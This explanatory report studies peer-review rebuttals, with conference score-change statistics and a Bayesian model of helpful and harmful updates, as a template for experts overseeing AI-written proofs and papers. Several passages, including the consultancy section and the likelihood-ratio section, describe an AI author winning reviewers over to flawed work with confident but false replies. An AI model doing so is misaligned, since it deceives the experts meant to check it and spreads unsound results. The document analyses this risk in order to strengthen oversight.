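# Author rebuttals and revisions as a model for expert oversight of AI-written research

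## How reviewers and authors exchange arguments, and why AI oversight might copy it

In peer review, experts judge a piece of research before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. Journals and mathematicians usually call these experts referees, and computer scientists call them reviewers. At many venues, authors can write a rebuttal, a reply to the reviews before the decision, and at some venues they can also submit a revision, a changed version of the work. The reviewers read the response and keep or change their verdicts, and then somebody more senior decides.

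Companies that build AI systems have a reason to study this exchange, because their systems now write proofs and papers that experts struggle to check. Experts could raise objections, read the system's replies, and only then give a verdict. It isn't obvious whether the replies would make those verdicts more accurate or merely more favourable.

Most of the evidence on that question comes from human authors, and much of it from machine-learning conferences, because some of them publish the whole exchange. The best known of these open-review venues is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which makes even its rejected papers public. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions to that year's meeting and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, a little over four per reviewer. It accepted 5,355 papers.

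ICLR's chairs, explaining their rules for 2027, separate two things that reviewers judge, correctness (whether the paper gives convincing evidence for its main claims) and significance (whether the finding is new, unexpected and important). They regard correctness as mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance as a matter of the community's taste. Acceptance depends on both, so a sound but dull paper can lose to a flawed but exciting one. Correctness matters most for checking an AI system, so a verdict is correct here if it matches whether the work's main claims are in fact sound, regardless of how the reviewer reached it.

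### One submission, from first review to final version

The handbook for the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, another big machine-learning meeting, sets out roughly the following steps for each paper (NeurIPS, 2026).

Reviewers read the paper without knowing who wrote it. Each one summarises it, describes its strengths and weaknesses, and rates its quality, clarity, significance and originality. They also give the paper an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. A reviewer who picks 3 for confidence, "fairly confident", also declares that they did not carefully check the mathematics.

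Each reviewer then asks the authors questions, ideally three to five, whose answers could change the reviewer's opinion. NeurIPS encourages reviewers to state what would raise or lower their score. ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide reprints a real review that does this. The paper proposed an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The reviewer could not see how a square had disappeared between two lines of a proof, or tell whether the authors were presenting two of their theorems as new. The reviewer was willing to raise the score if the authors clarified these points.

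The area chair is the senior reviewer who handles the paper, reads the reviews and the exchange, and recommends acceptance or rejection. At NeurIPS, the area chair writes an initial meta-review before the authors reply, identifying the objections that will decide the outcome. The area chair tells some authors that the problems, if real, are too large for a rebuttal to fix, and tells a few that everyone is happy with the paper. The rest get a list of key questions, for example about an apparent error in a proof that would invalidate the main theorem. NeurIPS asks the area chair to be ready to accept the paper if the authors answer all of these questions successfully, because the organisers intend the reply to have a real influence on the decision.

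Authors can reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters. They may report new results but may not change the paper, and the recommendation is still based on the original submission. Once the replies are posted, reviewers and the area chair can ask follow-up questions, and the authors can respond again. The reviewers and area chair then continue the discussion where the authors cannot see it. NeurIPS asks reviewers to revise their review and explain why if their evaluation has changed, and otherwise to confirm that they considered the reply. A score update is a change in the numerical rating between the first and final reviews.

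Finally, the area chair revises the meta-review, states whether the reply dealt with the main objections, and settles the recommendation with a more senior colleague. An area chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers must write a justification as thorough as a full review. If a paper is accepted, its authors prepare the final or "camera-ready" version, with one extra page, and NeurIPS expects them to update it in light of the reviews. This revision comes after the decision, so an author who concedes a point during the exchange can only promise to fix it later, and an explicit promise to do so is a commitment.

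### What authors may do in reply

Venues differ widely in how much they let authors do. The most restrictive common format is a single short document. CoRL (2026), the Conference on Robot Learning, gives authors one page, including references, to answer all the reviews. They cannot reply to reviewers individually or link to outside material, and they cannot change the paper until the camera-ready version. The organisers say the page is for correcting factual errors in the reviews and providing clarifications or details that reviewers requested. The *Author Rebuttal Phase Instructions* for ICCAD, a computer-aided design conference, describe a similar format, in which authors clear up misunderstandings and point reviewers to the relevant parts of the existing paper. The *Reviewing Guidelines* for ICDAR, a document analysis conference, are stricter about content. Authors may dispute the factual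 parts of a review but may not promise additional work to repair the paper.

Such a format helps an author whose paper the reviewer has misread. It helps much less when the paper has a fault the author could fix in a week, because the reviewer has to judge the faulty version.

At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), authors and reviewers exchange comments in three turns of up to 5,000 characters each: a rebuttal, a reviewer's follow-up and an author's follow-up. Reviewers then write a final justification stating whether the rebuttal addressed their main concerns, changed their evaluation or reinforced it.

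Among the large conferences, ICLR gives authors the most freedom to reply and revise. Its 2027 guidelines put a word limit on each comment but do not limit the number of comments, and authors can upload a revised manuscript as often as they like until the discussion closes. Software marks the changes from the original. Revisions can include new results, and ICLR gives authors a tenth page of main text for them. Reviewers do not have to read every version and may ignore changes that depart significantly from the original. Outsiders can also join the discussion under their own names. For the 2027 meeting, ICLR planned two weeks of discussion, from 5 to 18 November 2026, followed by four weeks in which only the reviewers and area chairs confer.

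Reviewers in this format can see an objection answered in the paper itself, because authors add the missing proof step or extra experiment before the final score. However, reviewers also have far more to read.

A leak disrupted this arrangement at ICLR 2026. Midway through the discussion period, somebody exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. People then reported threats, harassment and attempted collusion, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The organisers reset every score to its pre-rebuttal value, froze the discussion and brought in new area chairs to infer where each discussion would have ended.

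Journals work more slowly and usually let the author do more. An editor who sees promise in a paper but also serious problems asks for a "major revision". The authors then rewrite the paper over weeks or months and return it with a letter that answers the referees point by point. Often the same referees read the new version, and the cycle may repeat. Unlike at most conferences, the referees judge the revised paper rather than a promise to revise it. ACL Rolling Review's *In Cycle Author Response* (2022) describes a hybrid for research on language processing. Authors got five days to point out clear factual errors or serious misunderstandings, but revising and resubmitting the paper remained the main way to answer a review.

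Giving referees more time does not guarantee that they will reach a verdict. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculations. Referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on the proof and still could not certify it as a whole.

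### Why a developer might borrow the procedure

Hales's referees faced a problem that AI systems are now making common. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts, is part of a series that starts from the observation that AI has made papers easy to produce, but they still take a lot of work to referee. ICLR's chairs describe "paper-shaped objects" that people can now generate without being able to understand or verify the main claims. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, put ICLR's submissions for 2027 at 60,000, up from 20,000 a year earlier. AI can't account for all the growth in machine-learning papers, and ICLR's chairs acknowledge that much of it came before the tools were good enough to matter.

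Volume is one difficulty with AI-written research. Another is that some of it is wrong, and some is too long or too obscure for a person to follow. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported in June that the best model tested got six or seven of ten research-level problems right. In November Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the check and declared full confidence in the proof.

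When a proof is written in Lean, nobody needs to argue with its author about whether one line follows from another, but experts still have to establish that the formal theorem is the one the author announced and that it matches the written paper. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the solution's Lean code does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Papers that rest on experiments have no equivalent of Lean, so readers must rely on judgement throughout.

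A developer could copy peer review by making the AI system the author, human experts the reviewers, and itself the editor. The system would produce the work and write the replies to its reviewers. The developer would pick the experts, decide how long a reply may be and whether the system may revise its work, and act on the verdict, for example by releasing the result or holding it back. It could also use the verdict for training, rewarding the system when experts judge its work sound so that later versions produce more work of that kind.

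Something close to this arrangement has already happened, though without the training. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical foundation of particle physics, and a committee of five physicists examined the material. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first a bit too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They set stronger tests and the submission passed them, much as an author might satisfy a referee who asks for a further experiment. The physicists accepted the formal result, but Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying of the 1,147-page written proof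 that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. A hostile blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, denies that the result solves half of the prize problem on Yang–Mills theory.

The roles don't transfer perfectly. The physicists were editors as well as referees for a while, because they also decided when to release the proof, and they have since written that the group applying such a policy should not set it. A developer that acts as editor has a larger conflict of interest, because it owns the AI that wrote the work. Human venues also make a person answerable for the work, which is why NeurIPS does not allow AI systems as authors. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes moving part of the editor's job to a public forum where mathematicians would examine, discuss and correct AI-generated results before validating them.

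One hope for the exchange is that replies clear up misunderstandings. A reviewer who cannot see where the square went may have missed a definition two pages earlier, and a sentence from the author can save a sound proof from a bad score. An AI author could answer at any hour, and as many questions as the reviewer wants to ask. The other hope is that questions expose flaws. If the step is wrong, an author asked to justify it may fail or admit the error, and the reviewer learns something that reading alone did not reveal. STOC's organisers apply similar reasoning when they worry about speakers who cannot answer basic questions about papers that an AI model wrote for them.

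The fear is that a good arguer will win even when wrong. AI-safety researchers study a simplified version of this situation called consultancy, in which an AI or person argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and a judge may question them before deciding. In the missing-square example, an author whose proof is broken could reply with a confident paragraph that looks like the missing algebra. A reviewer who did not check the mathematics the first time might find it as convincing as the real algebra and raise the score.

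## Changing a reviewer's mind versus correcting it

A reviewer who raises a score after reading a rebuttal may have come to understand a sound paper, or may have stopped worrying about a real flaw. The two cases can't be distinguished from the score alone. Judging whether the exchange helped requires a standard that does not depend on the reviewer's final opinion.

The correct verdict, as the previous section defined it, is such a standard, because it depends only on whether the work's main claims are sound. It leaves out significance, which ICLR calls "entirely subjective". Two competent reviewers can disagree about whether a theorem is interesting without either being mistaken, but if they disagree about whether its proof works, one of them is wrong.

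Under this definition, a reviewer who rejects a broken proof because the notation is ugly has given a correct verdict, if only by luck. The definition leaves out the reviewer's reasoning because a developer deciding whether to release a result acts on the verdict. Over many works, a reviewer who judges by notation will also reject plenty of sound proofs, and those mistakes will count too.

### Scores, agreement and acceptance

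*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) documents that reviewers change their scores after rebuttals, but they sometimes do so for reasons that have little to do with the truth. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* describes reviewers who raised their scores just to end the exchange with authors, but were silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. An overall score also mixes correctness with significance, so an author can raise it by persuading the reviewer that the problem matters, without addressing the disputed step in the proof.

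Agreement among reviewers can be a sign that they are right, but it is weaker evidence once they have talked to each other, because their judgments are no longer independent. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for the US National Institutes of Health and put them on four panels, which judged grant applications from a shared pool of 25. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Average alpha within panels rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 after it, while alpha between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05, so each panel had reached its own consensus. The comparison between panels rests on only 12 applications, and the widening gap between panels narrowly missed the usual threshold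 for statistical significance.

Two of these panels initially gave the same application an average score of 3, on a scale where 1 is best. In one panel, the three assigned reviewers had all moved to 4 by the time the chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns for such a good score. One reviewer then changed to 5 and the other two followed at once, although the chair had mentioned no new fact about the application. The reviewers in the other panel stayed at 3.

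Discussion can also bring panels closer together. In an experiment at the 2018 European Symposium on Algorithms, which Hannah Bast ran and describes in *PART 1* in Communications of the ACM, two 12-member committees separately judged the same 51 papers. The correlation between their rankings rose from 0.46 to 0.63 after each committee discussed individual papers, then fell to 0.58 after a final round in which each compared its undecided papers with each other. Because the committees talked separately, their closer agreement is better evidence that discussion removed some mistakes, though they may still have shared a taste or a blind spot.

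Shared blind spots are a particular worry when the reviewers are AI systems. *APRES* (2026) found that panels of language models agreed with each other more than human committees at NeurIPS had, especially when the models came from the same family. Closely related models could easily make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that their verdicts were right.

Acceptance is an even weaker sign of correctness. Conferences turn down sound papers that seem dull, and they may reject a paper for reasons unrelated to its content. In 2025 NeurIPS reversed its decisions on 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent in reviewing other papers. But the acceptance decision is sometimes more accurate than the scores. That year, some area chairs found serious problems after the rebuttal that the reviewers had missed, and the conference rejected those papers despite high ratings.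 When some authors asked why they could not answer the new objections, the chairs replied that an extra round would have added weeks to the schedule.

### Counting helpful and harmful updates

An update is helpful if it changes a reviewer's verdict from wrong to right, and harmful if it does the reverse. An exchange improves the reviewer's accuracy if it produces more helpful updates than harmful ones.

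Suppose that before any replies the reviewer wrongly rejects *W* sound works and rightly rejects *R* flawed ones. The authors then reply, and the reviewer changes to acceptance on a share *a* of the sound works and a share *x* of the flawed ones. The net gain in correct verdicts is

*Wa* − *Rx*.

If a reviewer judges 50 sound works and 50 flawed ones and is right 70% of the time on each kind, 70 of its verdicts are correct. It wrongly rejects 15 sound works and rightly rejects 35 flawed ones. If replies then persuade it to accept 60% of the rejected sound works, it gains 9 correct verdicts. If they also persuade it to accept 10% of the rejected flawed works, it loses 3.5 correct verdicts on average, and the total rises to 75.5. If they persuade it to accept 40% of the rejected flawed works, it loses 14 and the total falls to 65. In this example, the exchange helps only if the reviewer is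 persuaded to accept less than about 26% (9/35) of the rejected flawed works.

At *x* = 40%, rebuttals still succeed much more often for sound papers than for flawed ones. The reviewer's decisions nevertheless get worse overall, because the rejected papers include more than twice as many flawed ones as sound ones.

The exchange can also change the verdict on works that the reviewer initially accepted. Call the flawed works among these *F* and the sound ones *S*. Questions may expose the flaws in a share *b* of *F*, and poor answers may lead the reviewer to reject a share *y* of *S*. The full gain is then *Wa* − *Rx* + *Fb* − *Sy*.

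| Work | First verdict | Number in the example | Possible change | Effect on correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Reject (wrong) | *W* = 15 | Reviewer accepts a share *a* | +15*a* |
| Flawed | Reject (right) | *R* = 35 | Reviewer accepts a share *x* | −35*x* |
| Flawed | Accept (wrong) | *F* = 15 | Reviewer rejects a share *b* | +15*b* |
| Sound | Accept (right) | *S* = 35 | Reviewer rejects a share *y* | −35*y* |

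An exchange that looked harmful may not be once these extra terms are counted. In the case where the total fell to 65, suppose that questioning also leads the reviewer to reject five of the 15 flawed works that had slipped through. The total then returns to 70, as long as the reviewer doesn't also start rejecting sound work. Rejecting five of the 35 sound works would cancel the gain.

The break-even point depends heavily on how many of the submitted works are sound and how accurate the reviewer already is. If only 20 of the 100 works are sound, the same reviewer wrongly rejects 6 and rightly rejects 56, and replies that win acceptance for 60% of the wrongly rejected works lower overall accuracy once *x* passes about 6%. If 80 are sound, the replies raise accuracy even if they win acceptance for every flawed work the reviewer had rejected. With an even split, a reviewer who is right 90% of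 the time makes fewer wrong rejections that replies could fix and more correct ones that they could overturn, so the limit on *x* is about 7%.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. A developer who thinks releasing a flawed result is three times as bad as holding back a sound one should count each flawed work that wins acceptance three times. In the original example, this lowers the limit on *x* from 26% to just under 9%.

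Researchers who study how people use AI advice already separate these effects. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that people should rely on correct advice and reject incorrect advice, so a measure needs to cover both. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that the literature often confuses relying on advice with deciding well. Researchers know the right answers in these experiments, so they can count both kinds of update directly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) did so for teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped, and the AI systems misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. Both rates were low, but when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the teams abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time.

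*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives a real example of the base-rate effect. Participants received advice from an AI system that was right on 75% of trials, and the researchers varied how much detail and explanation came with it. The share of trials on which participants followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice rose from 61.8% with the plainest version to 66.9% with the richest. This share rose because participants followed the AI more often and it was usually right, not because they had become better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI had usually been wrong, the same change in behaviour would have lowered their accuracy. A developer who tests an exchange on mostly sound work could see a similar improvement and wrongly conclude that its reviewers had learned to recognise flaws.

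### When a convincing reply is evidence

The same point can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, *a*/*x*, which compares how often sound work yields a reply that convinces the reviewer with how often flawed work does. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and the reviewer learns nothing about soundness from being convinced, however good the reply was.

By Bayes's rule, the odds that a rejected work is sound after a convincing reply are

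(*W*/*R*) × (*a*/*x*).

In the example, 30% of the rejected works are sound, so the odds that a rejected work is sound are 15 to 35 before anyone replies. If 60% of the sound works (*a*) and 10% of the unsound ones (*x*) get a convincing reply, the odds for works with convincing replies are 9 to 3.5, so 72% of them are sound. If *x* is 40%, the odds are 9 to 14, and only 39% are sound.

That 39% is higher than 30%, so the reply is evidence for the work. The reviewer should be a little less confident in the rejection but should not reverse it, because the work is still more likely to be flawed than sound. Reversing it makes sense only if the ratio exceeds *R*/*W*, the same break-even point as before, which is about 2.3 in the example. A reply that fails to convince the reviewer is evidence against the work. With *x* at 10%, about 16% of the works with such replies are sound.

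A more persuasive author can therefore make a reviewer less accurate, even if the extra skill helps sound work more than flawed work. Suppose an AI author gets better at writing replies, so that *a* rises from 60% to 90% and *x* from 10% to 30%. The likelihood ratio drops from 6 to 3, and the reviewer's correct verdicts drop from 75.5 to 73, which is still better than with no exchange.

The ratio depends on the reviewer as well as the author. In the missing-square example from the previous section, a confident paragraph might satisfy a reviewer who only reads it, but a reviewer who works through the algebra would find that the step fails. Such checking lowers *x*, though a reviewer without enough time to follow a correct derivation may also lower *a*.

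### True claims with bad arguments, and honest mistakes

Suppose a theorem is true but the paper's proof of it is broken. A reviewer who rejects the paper is correct, because the paper claims to prove the theorem and does not. ICLR's chairs ask whether convincing evidence accompanies the main claims. By that standard the paper also fails, provided "convincing" means that the evidence supports the claims and not just that readers find it persuasive. Otherwise, a broken proof that fools everyone would pass.

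The answer is different if the proof is fine and only the author's reply is bad. Asked about the missing square, an author might give a muddled explanation of a valid step. A reviewer who is persuaded by the explanation and accepts the paper is correct, while a more careful reviewer who notices the muddle and rejects the paper is wrong, despite having reasoned better. That rejection loses a sound result, and the loss counts against the exchange in the formula, as a lower *a* or a higher *y*.

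These cases show why reviewers should specify exactly what they are judging. Hansen's team thought that OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem probably contained a solution, though not the one in the accompanying paper. A reviewer could be right to accept the code and reject the paper. Revisions raise the same issue, because an author who repairs a broken proof produces a different work. A reviewer who rejected the old version and accepts the new one may have been right both times, so the formula applies only to replies that leave the work unchanged.

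An author may sincerely believe a false claim. A reviewer who looks for signs of evasion will then find none, and the author's reply may be patient, detailed and wrong. Accepting the work is still an incorrect verdict. An honest author who is shown the flaw might concede it, and the reviewer can then reject the work for the right reason, but somebody has to find the flaw first. An AI author that never tries to deceive anyone could therefore still do badly on this measure.

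### Why conference records cannot supply the numbers

Open-review conferences publish many thousands of exchanges, but *a* and *x* are hard to estimate from them because nobody has an independent record of which papers were right. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017), a study of the conference now abbreviated NeurIPS, states that there is no "ground truth ranking of the papers" and no known set that the conference should have accepted. An analyst can see that a reviewer moved from rejection to acceptance but cannot tell whether to count the change under *a* or *x*.

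Conferences can at least measure how often two groups of reviewers reach different decisions about the same paper. In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers split their programme committee in two and had both halves review the same 166 papers, a tenth of the submissions. According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), the halves disagreed on 43 of them, or 25.9%. If one half accepted a paper, there was about a 50% chance that the other did too.

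The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports the results. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, compared with the 35.1% expected if they had accepted papers at random. About half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run the process again. Authors replied to both sets of reviews, yet the correlation between the committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 before the replies and discussion to 0.586 afterwards.

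If replies had settled the main factual disputes, we might have expected the two committees to move closer together. But this test is weak, because authors did not always put equal effort into their two sets of replies, and many of the disagreements may have been about significance, which no reply could settle.

The 2021 result gives a rough bound. If every paper had one right decision, at least one committee was wrong on each of the 203 papers, so the committees' average error rate was at least 11.5%. The rate could have been much higher, because committees that agree can both be wrong, or lower, because a disagreement about taste need not involve an error. In a few cases the disagreement clearly did involve an error, because one committee noticed an incorrect proof and the other did not. To calculate *x*, however, the organisers would also have needed to know about the incorrect proofs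 that both committees missed.

More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Huang, an independent researcher, fitted a statistical model to 134,912 ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers. The work is exploratory, and the model understated disagreement in the 2021 experiment. Among papers that reached a decision, it estimated 21.9%, while the experiment found 26.6%. Huang had only the final scores, which reviewers settle after reading each other's reviews and the authors' replies. If those scores converge for any reason, the model treats the agreement as a sign of the paper's quality.

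Judges of peer reviews agree much more when they have an answer key. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and had a panel of three language models judge whether reviews had detected them. The panel's members agreed closely, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.93. A similar panel judged whether criticisms of the unaltered papers were real or spurious, without an answer key, and its correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58. Conference reviewers never have an answer key. To measure *a* and *x*, an experimenter would have to give reviewers works already known to be sound or flawed, and record their verdicts before and after the authors reply.

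## How often rebuttals change reviewers' scores

At the conferences with usable records, reviewers kept between 70% and 90% of their scores after the rebuttal. A reviewer who keeps the same score has usually kept the same verdict, so the low rate of change limits how much good or harm rebuttals can have done. Conference records rarely show whether the changes that did occur made the scores more accurate.

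The published figures look less consistent than they are because some count individual scores, some count papers, and one counts edits to the text of reviews.

### Conferences from 2016 to 2020

At NeurIPS 2016, reviewers changed 1,193 (9.8%) of the 12,154 reviews they had submitted before the rebuttals. According to *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, the changes affected 886 papers and moved the mean score by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. The analysts suspected that the rebuttals were not very useful, but nobody had kept the text of the first reviews, so they could not tell how many reviewers had rewritten their comments without changing their scores.

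*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020) gives a figure of 43% for how often ICML 2020 reviewers edited the text of a review after the authors replied. This much higher figure isn't comparable with the counts of score changes, because an edit might only be a line acknowledging the reply.

*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) compared 3,870 scores before and after rebuttals for the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Reviewers changed 13% of them, usually by one point on a six-point scale. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate by the computer scientists Nachum Dershowitz and Rakesh Verma that the changes probably affected acceptance for 6.6% of papers. Dershowitz and Verma's *Rebutting Rebuttals*, in Communications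 of the ACM, gives counts that would produce this figure. ACL accepted 51 papers whose acceptance had been well short of certain before their scores rose, and rejected 51 that had at least an even chance before their scores fell. These 102 papers were 6.6% of the 1,545 submissions.

*The effect of rebuttals*, from the 2020 edition of CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, counts papers rather than reviews. Among the 2,275 papers whose authors sent a rebuttal, the mean score did not change for 41%, and it moved by half a point or more for 183 (8%). Only six papers gained a full point, and CHI accepted all six.

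### Recent figures from ICLR and EMNLP

When an ICLR reviewer enters a new score, OpenReview replaces the first one, so researchers have to save the first scores before reviewers change them. For *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023), Huang, Huang and colleagues downloaded the ICLR 2022 reviews the day after their release and again four months later. *Paper Copilot* (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025) describes a permanent archive, in which scheduled programs fetch scores and comments from OpenReview and timestamp each copy.

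Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues used such archived scores from the 2024 and 2025 meetings in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*. Technical faults left fewer than 5% of papers without initial scores. In 2024, reviewers left 81% of scores unchanged and raised 17%. In 2025, they left 75% unchanged and raised 23%. They lowered about 1% in each year.

*From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) reports a higher figure, 29.7%, based on 3,006 reviews for EMNLP 2025. This language processing conference takes its reviews from ACL Rolling Review, which keeps both the first and the final scores.

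| Conference | Scores compared | Unchanged | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | 12,154 | 90.2% | not separated | not separated |
| ACL 2018 | 3,870 | 87.3% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| ICLR 2022 | 12,863 | 80.6% | 18.0% | 1.4% |
| ICLR 2024 | 26,878 | 81.3% | 17.4% | 1.3% |
| ICLR 2025 | 46,353 | 75.5% | 23.1% | 1.4% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 3,006 | 70.3% | not separated | not separated |

The table mixes different rules and scales, so it isn't good evidence that reviewers have become more willing to change their minds. EMNLP reviewers could change their scores in half-point steps, and 24.2% of all reviews moved by exactly half a point. ICLR reviewers in these years had to choose from 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a reviewer who had given a 6 and now liked the paper slightly better had to raise the score to 8 or leave it unchanged. Lu's dataset also has only about 1.5 reviews per paper, so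 it probably omits many of the conference's reviews. ICLR's own rate did rise between 2024 and 2025, but 2026 can't be added to the series because the organisers reset the scores after the leak.

Score changes look more common when we count papers instead of individual scores, because each paper has several reviewers. At ICLR 2025, reviewers raised 23% of scores, but the average score rose for 51% of papers. With four reviewers per paper, increases scattered at random would have reached about 65% of papers. The increases were therefore concentrated on certain papers, perhaps because those papers had better replies or because their reviewers influenced each other.

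### Small changes near the threshold

The most common score change at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 was from 5 to 6, which moved a reviewer's score from marginally below the acceptance threshold to marginally above it. The next most common changes were from 6 to 8 and from 3 to 5.

Suppose four reviewers give a paper 5, 5, 6 and 6, for an average of 5.5. The average rises to 6 if both of the lower reviewers move up to 6, or if one of the others moves from 6 to 8. Huang and colleagues found that a paper needed a final average of roughly 6 to be accepted at ICLR 2022. The same half-point increase would make little difference to a paper that started with an average of 3.

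Even modest changes in scores reorder the papers considerably. Kargaran and colleagues ranked the papers by average score before and after the rebuttals. ICLR accepts a little over 30% of submissions. Nearly a fifth of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttals dropped out of it afterwards, as did more than 40% of those in the top 5%. Turnover at a 50% cut-off was about half that at 30%.

Reviewers lowered so few scores that most of these papers must have dropped for another reason. The average score for 2025 rose from 4.78 to 5.15, so a paper whose scores stayed the same fell relative to others. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that authors with the very highest scores had little reason to seek higher ones, while those with lower but promising scores kept trying. If so, part of the reordering reflects how hard authors worked on their replies.

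In 2025 ICLR accepted 56% of the papers whose average scores rose, compared with 8% of those whose averages stayed the same. But the papers whose scores rose had started higher, averaging 5.21 against 4.30, which means many would have done better anyway. Gao and colleagues found a similar gap at ACL and concluded that score changes had a large effect on decisions. Dershowitz and Verma object that score changes often follow a decision the reviewers are already moving towards.

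At CHI, a paper's starting score mattered a lot. The highest-scoring rejected paper had a mean of 3.62. After the rebuttal, 169 papers rose from below that score to above it and were accepted, but only eight of them had started below 3.0. At EMNLP, about two-thirds of the half-point changes, or about 16% of all reviews in the dataset, crossed a boundary between recommendations.

### Scores that change without a rebuttal

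Between giving their first and final scores, reviewers read the rebuttal, but they also reread the paper, see what their colleagues wrote, and hear from the area chair. Comparing the two scores captures the combined effect of all these influences. Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, give this as the reason the effect of rebuttals is hard to measure.

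Some reviewers change their scores even when there is no rebuttal to read. At ACL 2018, reviewers changed 8% of the scores on papers whose authors sent no rebuttal, compared with 13% overall. Dershowitz and Verma infer that something other than the rebuttal causes about half of all changes. Kargaran and colleagues also found that many ICLR reviewers changed their scores within an hour of the reviews' release, if OpenReview's time stamps are reliable. Few authors could have written a serious reply by then.

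ICLR's records suggest that replies play a larger role. In 2022, reviewers raised only 2.8% of scores when authors did not respond, which implies that they raised about 23% when authors did. For 2025, the participation rates in Kargaran and colleagues' data imply roughly 4% without a response and 30% with one.

These gaps exaggerate the effect of replying. Authors who think their paper is hopeless tend not to reply, and a reviewer who receives no reply has little reason to reopen the review. In a fairer test, Dershowitz and Verma compared ACL papers that started with similar scores. They found no significant difference between papers with and without rebuttals in how often scores rose, fell or stayed the same. But only 348 papers had no rebuttal, and splitting them by starting score left small groups, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

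### Why so few scores fall

At ICLR, reviewers raised 13 scores for every one they lowered in 2022 and 2024, and 17 for every one in 2025. This is worrying if the exchange with authors is also supposed to expose flaws, because reviewers who question an author should sometimes discover that a paper is worse than it looked.

The 2022 data give a rough upper limit on how often that happened. About 35% of the first scores, or 4,500, were on the accepting side of the scale, and reviewers lowered 179 scores in total. Even if all 179 had started on the accepting side, reviewers would have lowered only 4% of their favourable scores. The exchange therefore can't have led reviewers to reject a large share of the flawed papers they had first accepted, unless there were very few such papers. A developer relying on a similar exchange to catch an AI author's mistakes would want to know whether reviewers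 lowered so few scores because the exchange rarely exposed flaws or because few of the papers they had first accepted were flawed.

One innocent explanation is that the weakest papers leave the exchange early. Of the 3,338 papers in the ICLR 2022 dataset, 667 were withdrawn by their authors or rejected by the organisers without a full decision. Other weak papers get no rebuttal, so their reviewers never see a bad answer that might lower their scores.

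Another explanation is that reviewers have already taken off points for the flaws they noticed. Suppose a reviewer can't follow a step in a proof and thinks it is as likely to be wrong as right. The paper deserves a 6 if the step is right and a 3 if it is wrong. A reviewer who gives the average, 4.5, will later move up or down equally often. Many reviewers instead give the 3 and offer to raise it if the author can explain the step. A good answer then raises the score, while a failed answer is recorded as no change, even though the reviewer has learned that the step is wrong. ICLR's scale makes a 3 less likely to drop, because the only score below it is 1, a "strong reject".

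Revisions may also explain some of the increases at ICLR, since reviewers may have raised their scores because the paper had been corrected. At ACL 2018, which did not let authors revise, 245 scores went up and 248 went down. Huang and colleagues suspect instead that ICLR's reviewers face social pressure because the public can read their reviews. The two conferences differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what caused the increases.

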